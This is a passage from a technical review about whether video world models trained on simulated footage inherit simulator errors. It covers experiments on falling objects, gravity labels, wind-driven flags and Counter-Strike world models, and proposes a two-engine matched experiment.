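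The scores do not isolate the cause of the loss. Wrong gravity is an unlikely cause, because at Kubric's 240 steps per second the error in a half-second fall is about a centimetre. Bounces are a more plausible cause, because engines simulate them poorly and the trajectory error includes frames after the impact. Other possible causes are that some of the real objects were flexible and that real scenes look different from rendered ones. *Apple-π* (2026), a later benchmark, also found that video models do worse on real cases than on simulated ones governed by the same laws. It attributes most of the drop to difficulty recognising and tracking objects under realistic visual conditions.

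Li and colleagues showed that training on simulated falls improved predictions of real ones, but they did not measure how much error the simulator introduced. Rebuilding each real scene in the simulator would have given a cleaner comparison, especially with separate scores for the fall and the landing, but they did neither.

### Repeats with a newer model

Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured weak gravity in recent video models and tried to correct it with synthetic video. They rendered 100 clips of a single falling sports ball, leaving out the bounce because it depends on the materials. On these clips they trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, for the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan. The model's average effective gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s².

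The improvement carried over to scenes outside the training clips. When two balls fell from different heights, the average difference in the time they took to cover the same distance shrank from 4.2 frames to about 1. Cubes sliding down ramps also accelerated more realistically. On the 361 real clips from PISA, the trajectory error fell from 0.148 to 0.127. The researchers also applied the two-stage PISA method to all of Wan, using the same 100 clips. This reduced the error on real clips slightly further, to 0.123, but raised effective gravity only to 4.07 m/s² in their own test.

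Every training clip showed an acceleration of 9.81 m/s², yet the adapted model moved only 58% of the way from its old value to the correct one. Accelerations in its individual videos ranged from 1.24 to 16.64 m/s². A larger training set might bring the model closer, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest trying 1,000 clips or more.

These scores depend on the procedure for generating video as well as on the training data. *Self-Refining Video Sampling* (2026) used a different procedure and obtained more accurate falls on PISA's real clips.

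### Heights and distances outside the training range

Li and colleagues next tested whether the fine-tuned model could handle falls unlike those in its training clips. They simulated single objects at distances of 1 to 5 metres and heights of 0.5 to 2.5 metres. The training range covered objects at most 3 metres away and at most 1.5 metres high. The average error in landing time was 0.091 seconds (about one and a half frames) inside this range and 0.187 seconds (about three frames) outside it. For comparison, a fall from 1.5 metres takes 0.55 seconds and one from 2.5 metres takes 0.71 seconds.

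Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, found a similar decline in a test covering more kinds of motion. They fine-tuned the same version of Open-Sora on 50,000 Kubric clips of falls, throws, and objects sliding up and down ramps. When they tested the model on greater heights, faster launches, and different slopes and friction, the error in acceleration rose from 3.32 to 6.15. Faster and steeper motion leaves room for larger errors, so some increase is to be expected.

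They then added a training penalty based on a physical rule. Acceleration stays constant in all five of their motions, so the penalty grew whenever the acceleration in a generated video changed. With this penalty alone, the model could satisfy the rule by making the object disappear. A second term, which compared the object's appearance with the simulated clip, prevented this. Together, the two terms lowered the error outside the training range to 5.16, still well above the original model's error inside that range.

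Li and colleagues conclude that their model may not have learned a general law that combines gravity with perspective. But its errors on distant objects could have another cause. A single picture often does not show how far away an object is, and the time the object takes to fall depends on that distance.

### Why one picture fits many fall times

Suppose a level camera is c metres above the floor. The line of sight from the camera to the bottom of a hanging object rises by s metres for every metre of distance. If the object is Z metres away, its height above the floor is

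Y = c + sZ.

An object dropped from rest at height Y lands after √(2Y/g) seconds. Its fall time is therefore

t = √(2(c + sZ)/g).

The first frame determines the slope of the line of sight, s, but not the car's distance, Z. A toy car 1 metre away can look exactly the same as one three times as large at 3 metres. If the camera is 0.5 metres above the floor and the line of sight rises 0.25 metres per metre of distance, the nearer car is 0.75 metres up and falls for 0.39 seconds, while the farther one is 1.25 metres up and falls for 0.50 seconds. Both fall times are correct for the same first frame.

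The ambiguity also affects how fast the object seems to accelerate. Perspective divides every vertical distance by Z, so the object's position in the picture, relative to the horizon, is proportional to

s − gt²/(2Z).

Gravity and distance appear here only as the ratio g/Z, so until the object lands, a fall 3 metres from the camera under normal gravity looks the same as a fall 1 metre away under gravity one third as strong. If a model overestimates how far away objects are, it will generate falls that look too slow, even if the gravity in its training footage was correct.

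A model that cannot tell the distance from the picture should generate a mix of fall times. The correct mix depends on how common each distance is. If a simulator's authors spread objects evenly between Z_min and Z_max, the probability density of the fall time is

p(t) = gt / (s(Z_max − Z_min))

between the shortest and longest possible times, and zero elsewhere. The factor t appears because, at longer fall times, the same small change in time corresponds to a larger change in distance.

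Li and colleagues used distances of 1 to 3 metres in their main training set and 2 to 18 metres in a later one. If the objects are spread evenly across each range, the two ranges give very different answers for the same picture in the example above.

| Distance of objects | Shortest fall | Median fall | Longest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 metres | 0.39 s | 0.45 s | 0.50 s |
| 2 to 18 metres | 0.45 s | 0.78 s | 1.01 s |

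No fall lasts longer than 0.50 seconds with the nearer placement, but 15 out of 16 do with the wider one. Every clip in both collections would obey the law of gravity, so checking the engine against measured falls would not reveal the difference.

The choice of where to place objects can therefore determine how long the model expects a fall to take, even though the people who made that choice may have thought they were only arranging a scene. This expectation is useful when simulated distances match real ones. They did in PISA's main training set, which may partly explain its success on real clips. A robot with its camera in a warehouse would need a different mix of distances. Shadows and familiar objects reduce the problem because they give the model some information about distance.

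By the same reasoning, misjudged distance could also explain the errors outside the training range. In the example, an object 5 metres away is 1.75 metres high and takes 0.60 seconds to fall. A model that treats it as 2 metres away, in the middle of the training range, will predict 0.45 seconds, even if it has learned gravity correctly. The error of 0.15 seconds is not far below the average of 0.187 seconds that Li and colleagues measured. Their test cannot distinguish a wrong law of gravity from a wrong estimate of distance.

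### Fifty tests of the mix of fall times

To test whether a model learns the right mix, Li and colleagues made a training set with as much ambiguity as possible. They placed the object in each of 1,000 starting scenes at random distances between 2 and 18 metres, resizing and moving it each time so that the first frame stayed the same. They also removed shadows and all other objects. They trained a model on 5,000 of these clips, then used it to generate 128 videos from each of 50 starting pictures.

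Individual videos were physically reasonable, in that the object's path through the picture matched a real fall at the distance implied by its landing time. However, the distribution of landing times was wrong for all 50 pictures.

The researchers compared the generated and simulated fall times with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap, at any time, between the shares of falls that have ended in each set. With 128 generated and 1,000 simulated falls, a gap of about 0.13 is enough to reject a match at the usual 5% level. Failing all 50 tests therefore shows that the mismatch was consistent, but gives little idea of its size.

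*Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (Li and Chen, 2026) measured the size of the mismatch using the models that the PISA researchers released. After fine-tuning, the average gap was 0.277, about twice the level needed to fail the landing-time test. The generated landing times also varied too little, with an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) 0.81 times that of the simulated times. Part of the mismatch may come from object placement, because the trajectory scores that Li and Chen quote belong to models trained on objects 1 to 3 metres away, while the landing-time test assumes 2 to 18 metres.

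The reward stage made individual videos more accurate but further reduced the variety in their landing times. Depending on the type of reward, the trajectory error on real clips fell from 0.076 to between 0.067 and 0.075, while the spread of landing times shrank to between 0.63 and 0.74 of the simulated value.

Li and Chen explain this with a short calculation, which also applies to falls. Suppose that 60% of the simulated falls that fit a picture are short and 40% are long, and that the model generates a short fall with probability p. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen recording is

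0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

This is highest when p is 1, so a reward for matching the recording favours a model that always generates the short fall. The logarithmic score used in ordinary training is highest when p is 0.6. With the matching reward, a mild bias in the simulated scenes can become a near-certainty in the model, which is a larger error than any in the footage.

Li and Chen also tested a correction on a 2-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, using simulated falls, throws, bounces and other contacts. Their method generates several videos for each picture. It rewards a video for matching the recording but reduces the reward if other generated videos have the same outcome, so training stops making an outcome more likely once it is common enough.

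| Cosmos version | Average gap in landing times | Width relative to simulation | Trajectory error on real clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.585 | 0.71 | 0.120 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.302 | 0.81 | 0.094 |
| Reward for matching the recording | 0.329 | 0.55 | 0.089 |
| Corrected reward | 0.241 | 0.86 | 0.089 |

The corrected reward came closest to the simulated mix without losing accuracy on real clips, but it still left a substantial gap. Ordinary fine-tuning on simulated footage of the other kinds of motion, with no falls, also reduced the gap, from 0.585 to 0.503.

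Reproducing the simulator's mix more closely helps only if that mix is right. A method that removes a model's own distortions will also make the model reproduce the simulator's placement of objects more faithfully.

### Imitating the nearest training case

The PISA tests leave it unclear whether a model fails because it has learned the wrong law or because it cannot determine the distance. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, removed most of that ambiguity by using a two-dimensional world. They used the Box2D simulator to generate clips of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball following a curved path under gravity. The models received the first three frames, which were enough to work out each ball's speed. All balls had the same density, so a ball's size indicated its mass.

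The researchers trained video diffusion models on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips, starting from scratch except for a pretrained component that compresses the video. They then compared the balls' speeds in the generated videos with the correct speeds.

For motion at constant speed, the largest model in the main comparison, trained on 3 million clips, had an error of 0.012 on balls with sizes and speeds inside the training range. This is close to perfect, since the measuring software alone accounts for an error of about 0.010. On balls outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range, which for a medium-sized model was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

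To find out what the models were doing instead, Kang and colleagues left gaps in the training data. In one experiment, all the balls moved either slowly, at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25, or fast, at 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a speed in between, the model tended to make the ball speed up or slow down until its speed was close to that of one of the two groups, even though no force acted on it. The error shrank when the researchers narrowed the gap or added a few examples from the middle of the range. In collisions, models did well on combinations of speeds that were missing from the training data but lay among trained ones, and badly on combinations outside that range.

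A second experiment shows how a harmless-looking choice in preparing data can create a false prediction. The training clips showed balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. When tested on slower balls, the model usually made them move too fast. The researchers then added mirror images of the training clips, a common way to increase variety in a dataset. The model trained with these clips sometimes predicted that a slow ball moving right would turn round and move left after the opening frames, even though every mirrored clip was physically correct and no clip showed a ball reversing.

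Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalization: the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule. Closeness here must depend on how the network represents the frames, not on velocity alone, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is nearer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left.

They tested what counts as close by pairing features in training and then breaking the pairs. For example, after training the model on red balls and blue squares, they showed it a red square, which turned into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests that set colour against shape. Overall, colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape. If large video models behave the same way, an object could take on the motion of a simulated object that shares its colour but not its material or shape. An artifact could then spread to scenes that the simulator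 never showed.

The models did much better at recombining familiar objects. In another two-dimensional simulator, Kang and colleagues chose four objects at a time from eight types, such as balls, bars and jars, and let them fall and collide. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the 70 possible combinations, with 100,000 clips of each, and tested them on 10 combinations they had held back. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal when the models had trained on 6 combinations, 18% with 30 and 10% with 60. Simulators can easily produce such variety, so this result supports the use of synthetic video, though the other experiments give equal reason for caution.

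The main limitation of Kang and colleagues' study is that its models were small and had seen only simple shapes. Their results may understate how broadly a pretrained model generalizes, since the PISA model did not reach comparable accuracy without its earlier training on ordinary video. Thozhiyoor and colleagues' adapter is further evidence of broader generalization, because it learned from single falling balls and also improved results for cubes on ramps.

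Later research has not settled the question. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites Kang and colleagues and a 2026 study by Huberman and colleagues as evidence that video models struggle to extend even simple mechanics beyond their training data. It adds that such research has focused on the videos rather than on whether the networks represent physics internally. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video models trained only to predict pixels and found that they reproduced physical laws to varying degrees.

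*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) compared the internal activity of three open video models with true physical values from a simulator. Linear formulas could recover an object's speed, direction and momentum, as well as the strength of gravity, from this activity. Changing the activity along the directions used by the formulas also changed the motion in the generated video, so the models used at least some of this information. But the formulas for Open-Sora, the model used in PISA, transferred poorly to altered scenes. A network can also represent speed and gravity correctly but combine them according to the wrong law.

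## Training on gravity that is wrong on purpose, and on a single flag

The PISA researchers tried to make their simulated falls match real ones, so when their model made mistakes, it was hard to tell whether the footage had caused them. An error is easier to trace when researchers know in advance what is unusual about the footage. One team deliberately set gravity in a game to the wrong value, and another limited its training footage to a single flag or a single ball.

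### The same jump at different gravities

In *PhysEditWorld*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built their dataset in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine, using 12 scenes that include a lunar surface, a bowling alley and a city street. They stored each play session as a list of commands, such as "jump" or "turn left". Software then replayed each list several times from the same starting state, changing only the strength of gravity. In each resulting group of clips, a character can step off the same ledge at the same moment but fall at different rates.

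The researchers fine-tuned the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 on 1,530 combinations of scene, commands and gravity from nine of the scenes. Gravity ranged from 0.05 to 20 times Earth's, and each clip's text prompt gave its value. They kept 170 combinations from the other three scenes for testing.

A generated video has no record of the forces in it, so the researchers measured falls indirectly. A separate network estimated the camera's position in each frame, and they took its vertical position as the progress of the fall. They then fitted a straight line to the speed before landing,

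v = at + b,

where the slope a stands for acceleration. The fit is scored by R², which is 1 when speed rises in a perfectly straight line, as it should under constant gravity without air resistance. To score the ordering, they took every pair of clips in a group and counted how often the clip with the higher requested gravity also had the higher a.

### Three clips from one group

The published measurements for Wan come from one group of three clips. The last column below shows what the trained model's accelerations would be if they rose in proportion to gravity, starting from the lowest value.

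| Requested gravity | Acceleration before training | Acceleration after training | Proportional to gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × Earth's | 0.0002 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.75 × Earth's | 0.0046 | 0.398 | 0.530 |
| 10 × Earth's | 0.0009 | 0.621 | 7.06 |

Before training, the camera barely moved at any setting, and average R² was 0.066. After training, average R² was 0.570 and all three pairs were in the right order. Hu and colleagues give the ordering score before training as 33.3%, but their formula gives 66.7% for the accelerations they report, because only one of the three pairs is reversed. This discrepancy matters little because the ordering score is weak evidence: three random numbers fall in the right order one time in six. The much larger accelerations after training are better evidence that training changed the model.

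Measured acceleration followed the order of the gravity settings, but it rose only 3.5-fold between the lowest and highest settings, while gravity rose 40-fold. Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement. A 3-metre fall at 10 times Earth's gravity takes a quarter of a second, or about seven frames, and smoothing such a short curve could flatten it. The camera estimates also have no fixed scale, so the ratios are reliable only if the scale stayed the same across the three clips.

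The paper's list of training gravities includes none of the three test values, although the paper uses 0.25 as its example of a label. If the list is right, the model learned to interpolate between gravity values rather than just memorising a separate style of motion for each label.

The team also tested LingBot-World, a game world model, by holding down the "forward" key at the edge of a rooftop. The player stayed near the edge in the original model but walked off and fell in the fine-tuned one, falling faster when the requested gravity was higher. The team showed selected cases and reported no error rates.

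### A cause or a speed setting

In one sense the model did learn about a cause. The experimenters changed only gravity, so the relationship between label and motion in the training clips was the effect of gravity in that engine. A model that reproduced this relationship exactly would correctly predict how changing gravity affects motion in that engine.

But the same three measurements could come from a model that treats the label as a playback speed, with low numbers for slow motion and high numbers for fast. The dataset may encourage this, because its creators added a program that slows the characters' animations in low gravity, where normal timing looked implausible. The footage therefore shows slower limbs along with slower falls.

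Jumps could distinguish a model that has learned lower gravity from one that has learned slow motion. A character that leaves the ground at speed u rises to a height of u²/(2g) and lands after 2u/g seconds, so at a quarter of normal gravity the jump should be four times as high and last four times as long. A drop from a fixed ledge should last only twice as long, because its duration is proportional to 1/√g. Slow motion would lengthen the jump and the drop by the same factor and leave the jump's height unchanged. The published score covers only downward acceleration, and either kind of model could rank those accelerations correctly.

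Newer datasets allow stricter tests. *PhysResponse* (2026) has 72,000 simulated videos of 20 kinds of interaction, and its benchmark estimates the gravity, friction and starting speed that best explain a generated video. Fine-tuning on these clips reduced errors in these quantities, even for kinds of interaction left out of training, and the improvement carried over to real videos. *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) provides a dataset of 130,000 clips with varied gravity, friction and bounciness.

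All this footage is labelled, unlike simulator artifacts. When a prompt states that gravity is 0.05 times Earth's, a model can keep that clip's physics separate from what it has learned about ordinary falls. Without the label, the model would have to average over the different gravities or infer from the picture which one applied. PhysEditWorld shows that a video model can learn to produce unusual physics on request, but not how much of that physics would appear in ordinary predictions if the footage were unlabelled.

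### A damping constant without a label

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* comes closer to the unlabelled case. It fine-tuned six video models on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The simulator used a damping ratio of 0.005 throughout, so a freely swinging lamp loses about 3% of its amplitude each cycle. The models never received this number, and a single picture of a lamp does not reveal it.

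After fine-tuning, Wan generated videos from a single picture of a lamp released at an angle, and the lamp's swing died away with a damping ratio of 0.0053. Before fine-tuning, none of the six models had produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, so Wan very probably learned the value from the training footage. A value of 0.005 is plausible for a lamp, so this is not an inherited error. But the same training would probably have taught Wan a wrong value too. Fine-tuning on a second set of clips with a different damping ratio could confirm this.

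The other models were less realistic. When given a single picture, three of them mostly produced swings that grew larger, which is impossible for a lamp that nothing is pushing. When the clip began with an earthquake that then stopped, all six models produced swings that faded at a reasonable rate.

The models also received numbers that fixed the period of the swing, but they took the period from the picture. Changing those numbers for the same object should have changed the period by 17%. In Wan's videos it changed by a median of only 0.31%, as estimated from the length that best fit the swing. In PhysEditWorld the opening picture is the same at every gravity, so only the label indicated how fast objects should fall. Whether a model uses a label therefore depends partly on what other information it receives.

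The models could learn small effects from the footage. A real pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training clips, but five of the six models reproduced it when shown two seconds of earlier motion. A version of Wan trained on several systems did much worse on brief events. When a rocking block struck the floor, its rotation speed fell by only 31% of the correct amount.

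This difference affects which simulator errors a model is likely to learn. Slightly wrong damping acts in every frame of a swing, so the model has many chances to learn it. A wrong bounce lasts only a few frames, and a model may fail to reproduce it because it reproduces bounces badly in general.

### Flags, balls and a waving arm

*Force Prompting* (Gillman, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) trained the video generator CogVideoX to respond to forces. A user supplies a picture and either a wind direction and strength for the whole scene or a push at one point. The wind model learned from 15,000 simulated clips, each showing 1 to 64 flags against one of 50 backgrounds, with varying colours, camera positions and wind. The push model learned from 12,000 clips of balls and 11,000 of a carnation.

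When the researchers retrained the wind model with only one flag in each clip, it still produced believable cloth but made other things move like cloth too. In one video a woman's arm rippled like fabric. Campfire smoke was unaffected by the wind, and confetti either did not respond or hung in the air.

Cloth is the only thing that moves in the one-flag clips, so the rules "cloth ripples in the wind" and "whatever the wind moves will ripple" predict the same frames. Whether the network applies the broader rule to an arm depends on its earlier training and on how it represents arms and flags. Its prediction about the arm can therefore be wrong even if the simulated flag is perfectly accurate.

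The full dataset contained no arms or smoke either, so new materials cannot explain why it worked better. Training on a single flag may let the network link the wind signal to one large rippling shape. With up to 64 flags of different sizes and positions, the common feature across clips is the direction of the wind, so the network may rely on its earlier training for the details of the motion. Gillman and colleagues blame too little variety in the scenes but did not test how the variety helped.

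The ball experiment had a similar ambiguity. Normally each clip showed two to four balls, and only the one that was pushed moved. The researchers removed the extra balls and trained the model again. Without balls that stayed still, the rule "move the object at this point" predicted the same motion as "move whatever can move". When someone pushed one hot-air balloon in a picture, the retrained model made all the balloons drift, and a push on a rose also moved its vase.

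With the full dataset, the wind model worked well on much more than flags. Gillman and colleagues showed people pairs of videos, one from their model and one from the original CogVideoX with the wind described in words. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the new model's video.

| Kind of motion | Better match to the wind | More realistic physics |
|---|---|---|
| Hair, clothing and lanterns | 91% | 50% |
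| Leaves, bubbles and confetti | 97% | 48% |
| Smoke, fog and snow | 84% | 53% |

The simulated flags taught the model to follow the wind, but its physics stayed about as realistic as before. This fits the researchers' view that their method controls abilities the generator already has. It also suggests that little of Blender's cloth behaviour spread to smoke and leaves. The evidence for the failures is weaker than for this success, because the researchers describe the one-flag and one-ball results through example videos and do not say how often each mistake occurred.

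The training captions also mattered. When the researchers removed words such as "wind" and "breeze" from them, fog stayed still more often and steam appeared from nowhere. Those words may have helped the network connect the simulated flags with the windy scenes it had learned from ordinary video.

In some of the model's videos of hair blowing in the wind, the person's face turned with the wind. Gillman and colleagues suspect that this false link came from the original training videos, which they think mostly showed hair blowing backward, and not from the simulator. Before attributing an error to the simulator, researchers have to check whether the model already made it before training on simulated footage.

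One wrong value in the ball clips would have allowed such a check. The simulator gave the bowling ball four times the mass of the soccer ball, but the real ratio is roughly 6 to 17. In the generated videos, soccer balls rolled farther than bowling balls at every force. This is correct, but it would be true at any of these ratios. Comparing how much farther they rolled in videos generated before and after training could show whether the model had learned the simulator's ratio.

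Developers may also want a rule to spread from one material to another. In *PhyCo* (2026), a model trained on simulated bouncing balls applied its bounciness setting to a person on a trampoline, who landed without rebounding when the setting was low. The researchers count this as successful generalization. As with the waving arm, the model applied a rule from one kind of object to another, and judging whether the rule belongs there requires knowledge of the second object.

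### Lowering the quality of the physics

If simulated data is useful because its physics is accurate, then spoiling the physics should reduce the benefit. Swastik R and Natesha B V (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Physics as Supervision* on a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures and does not generate video. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B on 14,597 simulated scenes, with answers taken from the simulator. According to the *PhysSim VLM Dataset* card, the questions cover collisions, stacks of objects, projectiles and fluids. In one example, the model sees two spheres approaching each other for 0.56 seconds and has to work out that they will collide at 0.78 seconds.

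The model's accuracy on *PhysBench*, a benchmark of physical understanding, rose from 40.7% to 47.6%. The test has 9,786 questions, so sampling error is well under a percentage point, too small to explain the gain. The largest gain, 20 percentage points, was in scene understanding rather than dynamics, the category closer to the simulated collisions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from practice at reading several frames together.

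*Synthetic Physics as Supervision* also reports in its abstract that the gains "track the physical quality of the synthetic signal", both after fine-tuning and after a second stage of training with rewards. But neither the abstract nor the dataset card specifies how the researchers degraded the physics, and the details affect what the result means. If they scrambled the answers, the model would have had less to learn from, as with wrong labels in any subject. If they weakened gravity consistently in both the scenes and the answers, the experiment would be much closer to a test of simulator artifacts.

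Even then, showing that the model inherited the error would require mistakes in the same direction as the altered physics, not just a smaller gain. For example, a model trained with weak gravity should predict that real objects land too late, and this error should grow as the training gravity gets weaker.

A training reward could also enforce an engine's mistakes. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on questions whose answers came from MuJoCo, and rewarded a model only if its answer was within 5% of the simulated value. When the engine is off by more than about 5%, the model is rewarded for matching the engine's wrong answer and not for giving the true one.

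The researchers reduced this risk by ending each simulation early if an object's acceleration spiked, for example when a block hit a pulley. They also removed about 15% of questions because a simplified version of the scene gave the same answer. The trained models solved 4 to 8 percentage points more of the International Physics Olympiad mechanics problems. Simulated answers can therefore teach physics that holds outside the simulator, at least when researchers remove the parts where the engine is least reliable.

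### A matched experiment with two engines

The most direct test of whether a video model inherits its simulator's errors would be to train two copies of the model on the same scenes, computed by two engines with a known difference. No published experiment appears to have done this. *PolySim* (2025) trains humanoid robots in several engines at once to make them less dependent on any one, but its models choose movements rather than predict video. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compares learned simulators trained on a particular MuJoCo model with others that were not, also without video. In *Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models* (2026), swapping the simulator changes the video, but that simulator supplies the motion while the video is being generated.

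A pendulum would be a good first case. In the GAUGE tests, its period was 1.25 seconds in Isaac Sim and 2.82 seconds in Genesis, a difference far larger than the likely measurement error. Video models are also good at learning sustained motion, such as a swing.

Both sets of clips should start from the same positions and pass through the same renderer, so that they differ only in how the objects move. A study of still images, *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026), shows why. The researchers trained models to spot physical mistakes in rendered pictures, such as a shadow pointing the wrong way. When they produced the same kinds of mistake by a different method, one model's score for naming the mistake fell from 64.0 to 40.8 out of 100, because it had partly learned to recognise how the pictures were made.

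The comparison also has to allow for the model's own errors. Wan's objects fell too slowly even before Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained it on simulated drops, so a slow fall after training on a faulty engine might be left over from before. Training two copies deals with this. Let m₀ be the value the model produces before training, and e_A and e_B the values in the two engines. If training moves the model a fraction λ of the way toward whatever it sees, the two copies will produce

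m_A = (1 − λ)m₀ + λe_A and m_B = (1 − λ)m₀ + λe_B.

Subtracting one from the other removes m₀ and leaves

λ = (m_A − m_B) / (e_A − e_B).

A λ of 1 means the model inherits the whole difference between the engines, and a λ of 0 means it inherits none. If the two copies produced pendulum periods of 1.5 and 2.3 seconds, λ would be 0.8 / 1.57, or about 0.5.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues' adapter raised Wan's gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², so λ was 0.58. If λ stays the same, training with gravity set to 5 m/s² should give about 3.7 m/s². If the adapter mainly taught the model to make objects fall faster, the result should be closer to 6.4 m/s². Testing this would require only one new set of 100 clips.

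A larger version of this experiment could use PhysEditWorld. One copy of a model would train only on clips at half Earth's gravity and the other only on clips at twice Earth's gravity, with the labels removed. Training one model on an unlabeled mix of both would instead be a form of domain randomization. The character animations would need the same timing in both sets, or the models could learn playback speed instead of gravity.

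Changing gravity tests only the effect of a wrong parameter value. *Physical AI* also lists missing mechanisms and solver artifacts as things to check in engine data, and a model may not pick those up as easily. A second experiment could use collisions, which differ widely between engines. It would need a control trained on correct collisions, because a model that cannot reproduce any impact will give a low λ regardless of its training footage.

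The scoring should measure motion directly. In *RigidBench*, training Wan 2.2 on simulated clips improved the paths of objects but hardly changed a standard measure of image similarity. Both copies must also generate long videos by the same procedure. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, keeping fewer new frames from each window before starting the next one increased Wan's damping up to about twofold, even though the training footage was the same.

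Both copies should then continue real footage whose outcome is known, first of pendulums and then of objects that neither engine simulated, such as a swinging handbag. The pendulums would show whether the error persists when the pictures are real rather than rendered. The handbag would show whether the error spreads to other objects, as the flag's rippling spread to the arm. Repeating the training with increasing amounts of real footage would show how much is needed to remove the error. Such a result would also provide a known case for trying out tests for inherited errors in finished models, whose training footage is often secret.

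## Counter-Strike world models and the rules of a game engine

The closest anyone has come to a matched two-engine experiment is *Kuration SDK* (Desai, Song and colleagues, October 2026), which trained the same world model on recordings from two versions of Counter-Strike, a team shooting game. It found one of the resulting models clearly worse to play. The recordings also differed in their players and capture methods, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the engine. Games also raise a problem that falling balls do not, because a game's rules are correct for the game even when they would be false anywhere else.

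### How DIAMOND predicts the next frame

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) describes DIAMOND, a world model built to train agents for Atari games. The researchers later trained a larger version on 87 hours of people playing Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO), all on the Dust II map.

DIAMOND receives the last four frames and the key presses and mouse movements that went with them. The recordings run at 16 frames per second, so it sees a quarter of a second of play. It is a diffusion model, but its output is an estimate of the clean next frame instead of the noise. The loss is the average of

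‖D(x̃, past frames, past actions) − x‖²,

where x is the true next frame, x̃ is its noisy version and D is the network's output. Generating a frame takes three denoising steps. The new frame then replaces the oldest of the four, and the player presses another key. All this happens at 56 by 30 pixels, after which a second network enlarges the picture.

The real engine stores the player's coordinates and checks them against the map. DIAMOND has neither coordinates nor a map, so it can stop at a wall only if it learned from its training clips what the screen shows when a player pushes forward and cannot move.

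### Cars, jumps and teleports

When Desai and colleagues played DIAMOND, the picture stayed coherent for about 30 frames, or two seconds. After that, the player could teleport to a similar-looking part of the map, walk through parked cars, or jump repeatedly against a wall.

Counter-Strike's engine does not let players walk through cars, so the model cannot have learned to do so from the engine. Desai and colleagues attribute the error to the fact that players rarely walk into obstacles. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-penetrating World Models*, found the same failure in newer models. They gave six models commands that led straight into an obstacle, and on average the generated video passed through the obstacle or erased it on 74% of routes. A small network given the models' internal activity could predict most of these collisions before the models had generated the frames. That activity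 therefore contained information about the obstacle, and Dai and colleagues think the models failed to use it because training videos rarely show a blocked command. The comparison with DIAMOND is loose, because DIAMOND takes key presses as commands and five of the six models take camera movements. The sixth also takes key presses, and it usually backed away from the obstacle and failed on only 11% of routes.

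The way researchers labelled the CS:GO footage may have made blocked commands even rarer. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, collected it by joining public servers as spectators, so they had no record of which keys players pressed. They wrote rules to infer key presses from changes in a player's position and speed. These rules could easily miss the key press when someone holds "forward" against a wall, because the player isn't moving. Pearce and Zhu also removed periods when the player stood still. Both steps could discard the clips that show that walls are solid, though nobody has measured how many.

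Minecraft provides cleaner evidence that players' habits matter. *GameFactory* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on recordings of people, in which "forward" made up 50% of key inputs and "backward" 0.3%, with one trained on scripted play that used all the keys about equally. The model trained on human play stood still when told to walk backward and moved forward when told to jump on the spot, while the other followed both commands. Both models were trained on the same game, so its rules cannot explain the difference.

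There are two opposite explanations for the repeated jumps. Counter-Strike ignores the jump key in mid-air, but Alonso and colleagues think players press it there too rarely for the model to learn this. Desai and colleagues think the footage contains so many double jumps that the model treats them as normal. Neither team counted how often either happens in the footage. Desai and colleagues also say that the game never allows repeated double jumps, which conflicts with their explanation because footage of the game cannot contain moves the engine forbids.

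One possible explanation is "bunnyhopping", in which a player jumps again on landing. An agent that Pearce and Zhu trained on this footage sometimes bunnyhopped, so the players probably did too. If the inferred key press came a frame or two early, the clip would seem to show a successful jump from mid-air.

The model's short memory is the most likely cause of the teleports. Alonso and colleagues report that the model may generate a new area of the map when the player approaches a wall or loses visibility. Only the last four frames indicate where the player is, and if they show a blank wall, they could match many places on Dust II. Alonso and colleagues expect more data and a larger model to fix many of DIAMOND's failures, but not this one. *WorldCam* (2026), a later model trained on gameplay, tracks the camera's position and direction and keeps scenes consistent for longer than its window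 of frames.

The game's respawn rule could also contribute to the model's teleports. The footage comes from deathmatch, a mode in which players who die reappear at a random place on the map. If the training clips include these moments, the model was trained on real teleports. Checking whether its own teleports tend to follow an apparent death would help separate this cause from poor memory.

### Two recordings of the same map

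Desai and colleagues first retrained DIAMOND on the CS:GO footage and came within 5% of its published scores. They then trained the same network on 8,635 recordings of the newer Counter-Strike 2 (CS2), which a partner captured on game servers. The two collections matched in map, frame rate, action encoding and size. The CS2 model failed in the same ways, but more severely, and responded less well to key presses.

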